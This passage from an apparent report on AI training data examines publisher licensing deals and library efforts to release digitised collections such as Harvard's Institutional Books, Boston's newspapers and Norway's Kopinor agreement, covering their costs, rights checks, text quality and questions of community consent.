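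The reply is only partly convincing. Thomson Reuters did sue ROSS, a small start-up, because ROSS wanted its customers. A start-up that succeeds, as Anthropic did, also becomes large enough to be worth suing. But there is no public evidence that any company signed a licence in order to burden its rivals. Developers' wish to avoid lawsuits and get clean, current text explains the deals well enough.

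Licence fees can disadvantage small developers even if nobody intends them to. A $20 million annual licence for one newspaper would use up much of a typical start-up's budget. In *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, Peukert (2025) predicts that one-off deals will concentrate both the AI industry and publishing in fewer hands, and proposes standard terms open to every developer instead. The drawback for publishers is that they could no longer refuse to license their text to a competitor, as Thomson Reuters did.

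Small publishers have gained least. Radsch describes local newspapers, Indigenous media and non-English outlets as effectively absent from the market. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are worst placed, because large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers to discover them. The Reuters Institute quotes an industry figure who has noticed that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian site Man of Many, says News Corp's deal is an exception that other publishers mistake for a baseline. His site is one of the 500 signed to ProRata.

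Even publishers with AI licensing deals have lost readers. According to Radsch, chatbots at first sent these publishers noticeably more visitors than they sent others. That advantage had almost gone by the end of 2025, as chatbot users' click-through rate to publishers fell six-fold.

Writers may get little of the money. HarperCollins' authors got half, but their contracts gave them a say. Newspaper staff in the United States usually don't own their articles, so their employer can keep the whole fee. In the EU, journalists are entitled to part of what publishers earn from the press publishers' right, as a source points out in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*. But that right covers only recent articles.

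The public list includes small languages, but through their largest publishers. Schibsted's deal with OpenAI, for example, covers Norwegian and Swedish newspapers, and the company described it as a source of up-to-date summaries, not training text. The licences for training a model in a small language came from publicly backed projects, the Dutch GPT-NL and the Norwegian National Library's models, which had too little other text to use.

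## Reports from institutions that opened their collections

Commercial licences mostly cover text that publishers sell. Libraries and archives also hold a great deal of text that nobody sells, and several have recently published it in bulk or trained models on it themselves. Most of the evidence comes from the people who ran these projects, who describe their files and methods in detail but have less reason to dwell on disputes with partners. The sample is also skewed, because a library that decides against opening its collection seldom publishes its reasons. Most of the projects below had wealthy funders or government backing, so they are a poor guide to what a small archive could manage.

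### A million books from Harvard

Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. Copyright on nearly all of them had expired, but contracts still restricted the scans. HathiTrust keeps a copy, and its *Requesting and Using Research Datasets* describes the limits on Google's scans. A university has to sign an agreement with Google before its researchers can get the files in bulk, and they may use them only for scholarship. A start-up could not get the scan of an 1870 book this way, even though the book was out of copyright.

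In 2025, the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at Harvard Law School Library that publishes library collections as data, released most of the text. Microsoft and OpenAI supported the work with unrestricted gifts, and Google helped retrieve the files and make the release possible. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes. Retrieving the files took at least 15 days, partly because the team had to ask the system to prepare most of them. The team did not receive about 71,000 of the volumes, perhaps because nobody had scanned them.

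The rest came to 394 million pages in more than 250 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, produced 248 billion tokens from this text, while a Mistral model's tokeniser produced 311 billion. Token totals from different projects can therefore differ by a quarter just because the projects used different tokenisers.

To decide what it could release, the team looked up each volume in HathiTrust's rights database and kept those marked as public domain, public domain in the United States, or free of all rights under a Creative Commons waiver. After removing volumes without text, it had 983,004 books and 242 billion tokens. Only 16,902 volumes had a known copyright, which suggests that Harvard and Google had mostly chosen old books to scan. A library with more modern books would have to hold back far more.

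The American label is not enough in countries where copyright lasts longer, so a developer in Germany would have to recheck some of the books.

Google's software had turned the scans into text, which averaged about 88 out of 100 on each of two automatic quality measures. But the text kept the layout of the printed page, so lines broke mid-sentence and page numbers interrupted paragraphs. Cargnelutti and colleagues had an AI model label about 235,000 sample lines as headings, paragraph text, page numbers and so on, then trained a much smaller model to imitate it. The small model agreed with the labels only 71% of the time, but that was accurate enough to guide a set of rules for rejoining paragraphs. A single Apple chip processed about 860,000 volumes in five days. The clean-up covered only the five most common languages and missed most page numbers. The team also published the original text,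 so users can redo the clean-up with better tools.

The launch terms of the Institutional Data Initiative's *Institutional Books 1.0* caused the most trouble. Anyone could download the books after giving contact details, but only for noncommercial use. Companies had to write to the initiative first, and nobody could redistribute the text. On Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, the user PatentPilotAI (2025) predicted in *License discussion* that big AI companies would take the books anyway and everyone else would avoid using them. Another user worried that researchers could not release their own results under permissive licences. The initiative replied that the final version would have a permissive licence, and that the early terms were an experiment in setting norms that favour public-interest projects.

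*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) lists three models trained on the Institutional Books collection. K2-V2 is a general reasoning model. The other two are historical models: TypewriterLM learned only from English text published before 1913, and talkie-1930 only from English text published before 1931. Researchers can use such historical models to study what a model could predict about later events.

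Early users also found that software designed for web pages damages a library collection. It often discards every language except English, which would remove half of the Harvard text, and it deletes repeated passages, which breaks up books. The August 2026 version of the collection, with 217 billion tokens, instead labels each paragraph's language, marks duplicates and separates title pages and indexes from the main text, so users can decide what to drop.

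Lowry-Duda and colleagues also measured how well a small modern model predicts each paragraph. The median score was about 2.5 bits per byte for seventeenth-century books and 1.0 for mid-twentieth-century ones, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. A filter that keeps only predictable text would therefore discard the oldest books first, partly because of their unfamiliar spelling and partly because of scanning errors. The initiative has since published a paper on extracting pictures from the books.

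### Boston's newspapers

Boston Public Library holds tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has put about three million online. People could already read the online pages, but the text software had extracted from them was often too garbled for anything except a rough keyword search.

In August 2026, the library and the Harvard initiative released new text for 1,473,635 pages from 1795 to 1930, all out of copyright in the United States. Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the trading firm Jane Street supported the work with unrestricted funding. This is the closest recent example of AI companies paying for library text. The library and the initiative have published the dataset, software and models openly, and the funders did not buy exclusive access.

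Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, explain that AI models make more mistakes when they read a whole newspaper page at once. Some get stuck repeating the same word. The team therefore cut each page into an average of 56 pieces and processed each one separately. To train the software that makes the cuts, people drew 9,028 boxes on sample pages and checked another 38,457 that earlier versions had drawn.

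The team estimated that producing the text with leading commercial models would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000. It instead used a small, freely available model on eight graphics cards, at a fraction of the cost. This produced 16.3 billion tokens, compared with 14.7 billion from Tesseract, a traditional program.

In a funeral notice from 1910, the old text had "a eyo" for one mourner's surname and was missing most of the clergyman's name, while the new text reads "Mrs. Clifford Prevost" and "Rev. C. Oscar Ford". But the new software sometimes fills gaps with likely words. It correctly restored missing letters in a damaged advertisement for storage rooms, and the same guessing could also put a plausible but wrong name in a death notice. The dataset also includes Tesseract's text, so researchers can compare the two.

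Boston's pages average about 11,000 tokens, more than the figure used in the earlier estimate for the British Library (2,000 to 5,000 words per page). At that density, the British Library's newspapers would hold roughly 5 to 9 trillion tokens instead of 1.2 to 5.3 trillion. The true figure could be lower, because many British pages may be smaller and damaged text takes more tokens per word.

### Common Corpus and a French mistake

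Developers can also assemble library text themselves. Some libraries offer "collections as data", which are large downloads of text, page images and layout files. Langlais and colleagues built much of the historical part of Common Corpus from these downloads. When a library offered no such download, they requested items through its API if it had one. They collected about two million books from the Internet Archive this way, and 50,000 Dutch books and periodicals from Delpher, the Netherlands' portal for digitised publications.

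The historical collection covers 13 main languages, including Luxembourgish, Serbian and Greek. Langlais and colleagues relied on established institutions' copyright statements where they could. Otherwise they applied a test based on when the author lived and when the work appeared, and they filtered the Delpher items to match Dutch law.

Scan quality was a persistent problem. The project had to write its own correction software, and some original pages were too decayed for any software to recover. The project also filtered out toxic passages and removed personal information. The corrections make the text more useful for training, but a historian who wants to know exactly what a newspaper printed should still check the scan.

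Rights checks can also fail. The French project Lucie tried to use as little copyrighted material as possible, and most of its old newspapers, books and magazines are in the public domain. But Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) report in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* that after training began, they discovered copyrighted material in text from Persée, a French platform of digitised publications. It amounted to 5.75 billion tokens. They left that text out of the public dataset and published a list of its web addresses instead, but the finished model had been trained on it twice. It made up only 0.37% of the model's training, so the harm was probably small.

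Lucie also uses English articles that other researchers had extracted from nearly 20 million newspaper scans released by the Library of Congress in its Chronicling America collection. A library that publishes its scans once can therefore supply many projects without dealing with each of them.

### Norway pays its newspapers

Public-domain collections require no payment to rights holders, but most of Norway's newspaper text is still in copyright. After the Mímir experiment, the state decided to pay publishers and give developers free access to the models trained on the newspapers.

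The National Library signed an agreement with Kopinor, the rights holders' organisation, on 19 December 2025. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million kroner a year, about $4.5 million at ten kroner to the dollar, and the sum rises with consumer prices. In return, it can train on the text of newspaper articles that are more than a year old. The agreement excludes pictures, magazines, the trade press and books, although the experiment had tested books.

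According to the agreement's preamble, Mímir established the "substantial value" of protected material. De la Rosa and colleagues found that this material clearly improved models trained from scratch, but the gain almost disappeared when training began from an existing model, which the agreement allows. The price may therefore reflect negotiation more than a measured effect on the models.

Norwegian law allows extended collective licensing, which also covers rights holders who never joined the licensing organisation, as the EU's licences for out-of-commerce works do. Once the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor to grant these licences, the library does not have to find every freelance writer in an old newspaper. Rights holders can withdraw their work, but only from future training. They can also list articles for removal, for example because of defamation or privacy, and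 the library must update its corpus every three months.

The National Library of Norway may release general language models but not specialised ones that could deliver a news service. Its *NB-License* (2026) lets anyone use the models for free, including commercially. The two main conditions are that users must not deliberately recreate the training text or offer services whose primary purpose is to replace the licensed newspapers. The library acknowledges that these restrictions mean the licence does not meet the standard definition of open source.

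Publishers in the agreement are exempt from the ban on competing news services unless they withdraw their work. This gives them a reason to stay, because a newspaper that opts out loses the right to build its own news chatbot on the model. The library has to watch for breaches and can terminate a user's licence. It will probably detect breaches by public chatbots more easily than breaches by a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

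Other developers do not get the training corpus. They need their own agreements with publishers, and the library will then help deliver the text. Norwegian universities may train research models on the corpus with the library's permission, but must release them under the same licence. If the agreement ends, models the library has already released remain available.

The scheme resembles Kopinor's older licence for showing books online to readers in Norway. The Dutch project GPT-NL instead made agreements with news publishers and other partners. Norway's approach gives a public project the text without charging each developer, but taxpayers pay whether or not anybody uses the models, which foreign companies can also use for free.

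### What the text costs

Some libraries charge developers directly. Source Library's *AI & Data Licensing* offers training rights to its translations and transcriptions of old texts for at least $250 per book, or $200,000 a year for the whole collection. The licence includes the files in bulk, so the buyer doesn't need to crawl the site. These prices can be compared with those of other sources of text, though publishing them doesn't show that anyone has paid them.

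The token counts in the table are based on an assumed 133,000 tokens per book. For Norway, the count is about 12 billion tokens, based on the 9 billion words of protected newspapers in the Mímir experiment. The current Norwegian corpus may be larger, which would lower the price per token.

| Source of text | What the money buys | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Boston's scans, if a leading commercial model had read them | Text from existing images | $15–50, once |
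| Norwegian newspapers | A year's permission to train | About $375 |
| Source Library, per book | Training rights to translations and transcriptions | At least $1,900 |
| HarperCollins books, licensed to Microsoft | Three years' permission to train | About $37,500 |

Norway pays about 3% of HarperCollins' price for each year of use. This is unsurprising, because a year-old newspaper article has little sales value and the library already had most of the text. For out-of-copyright newspapers that a library has already scanned, producing good text now costs so little that money is probably no longer the main obstacle. Scanning the remaining newspapers is still slow.

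### Costs to the institution

Opening a collection takes staff as well as software. According to Brygfjeld (2025), Norway's library received funding for computing and for 10 to 12 new full-time posts to supply free language models, bringing the team to about 20.

Scanning takes even more labour. Boston Public Library (2025) announced a project to digitise hundreds of thousands of historically significant items. In WBHM's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive*, staff say that they feed every item through a scanner by hand, at 300 to 400 pages an hour, and that they hoped to finish 5,000 documents by the end of that year. At that speed, Harvard's 394 million pages would have taken one full-time operator about 540 years.

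Libraries accepted restrictive contracts from companies that offered to do the scanning, and the restrictions can last much longer than the scanning itself. Harvard's books became available as a dataset 19 years after scanning began, and only with Google's cooperation. A library that signs a new contract should ask for a fixed date after which it can publish the files itself.

AI crawlers burden even institutions that never chose to supply a training set. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), Michael Weinberg of the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of New York University and the University of Exeter, surveyed 43 cultural institutions. Thirty-nine had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. Institutions with traffic problems were probably more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how common these problems are.

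Crawling a digitised newspaper uses a lot of bandwidth because each page is a large image, and a search page can generate endless new addresses for a crawler to follow. Staff then have to block traffic or buy more capacity. Langlais and colleagues note that even projects dedicated to sharing knowledge have added protections that make their sites worse for readers.

A bulk download can reduce the load on an archive's servers, since a developer copies one set of files instead of requesting 1.5 million pages. But it helps only if developers know about it and use it. In its *AI & Data-Mining Licensing*, Source Library asks developers not to bypass its controls to scrape the full corpus, which suggests that it doesn't assume they will cooperate.

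The effect on income depends on what the institution sold before. Boston already offered its scans free online, so releasing better text probably cost it little. For the British Library's newspapers, subscriptions to its partner's website pay for the next batch of scanning. Publishing all the text for free would help developers but could slow further scanning. A library could reduce this problem by releasing each batch after its partner has had a few years to sell it.

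### Who gains, and who should decide

The improvements made for AI can also help ordinary readers. Boston expects its new text to let a genealogist find an ancestor's death notice without browsing whole issues. Other libraries can adapt the software for free. Developers without much money also benefit, because they cannot pay for private archives or commission scanning on this scale. If every library charged $200,000 a year, a large company could easily pay, but a university team might have to give up.

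Opening library collections benefits small languages, but the benefit is easy to overstate. The Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* points to the Harvard collection's Latin and Ancient Greek, and to its potential for Scottish Gaelic and Ukrainian. But Lowry-Duda and colleagues needed 30 books in a language to build a small statistical model of it, and only 82 of the collection's about 250 languages had that many. At the average book length, each of the roughly 168 others has less than about 7.4 million tokens. Harvard's librarians collected for American scholars, so a library in a country where people speak one of these languages will often have far more books in it.

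Many people object that companies will profit from collections that public money preserved. The complaint is fair when crawlers overload a library's servers and contribute nothing, but it is a weaker reason to restrict public-domain text, because everyone has the right to use it and big companies can best afford to get around a restriction. Users who criticised Harvard's noncommercial terms made the same point. The initiative responds that publishing valuable data gives libraries some influence over how developers behave. It is too early to tell whether that works.

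A library could instead ask companies that use its text heavily to share its costs, as AI companies did when they helped fund the text extraction in Boston. Unrestricted funding leaves the library in control but dependent on donors who can stop giving. Norway's annual fee is more predictable for publishers, although either side can end the agreement from 2028.

Old text also contains racism, sexism and outdated facts. At least 60% of the volumes on Harvard's list date from 1820 to 1920, so a model trained heavily on them could absorb that period's views on medicine or race. Harvard and Boston publish the material unaltered with warnings, while Common Corpus filters it. Leaving the text intact is better for historians, who need to study those views, and developers can still filter their own copies. Publication dates would help them do so, but nearly a third of the Harvard records have no usable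 date.

Filtering does not address records that a community never agreed to share. An anthropologist's notes on a ceremony may be out of copyright, and the people they describe may never have owned the copyright. Harvard invites rights holders to report mistakes, and Norway's removal list is also for rights holders, so neither clearly gives such a community a say.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition software from recordings that Māori speakers had contributed, and kept control of the data under a licence intended to ensure that Māori benefit. Withholding text can leave a language poorly served by mainstream chatbots, but this mainly harms the community that speaks it, which is a good reason to let that community decide. Libraries need to ask the community before publishing, because they cannot recall a dataset once people have downloaded it, or remove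 its contents from models already trained on it.
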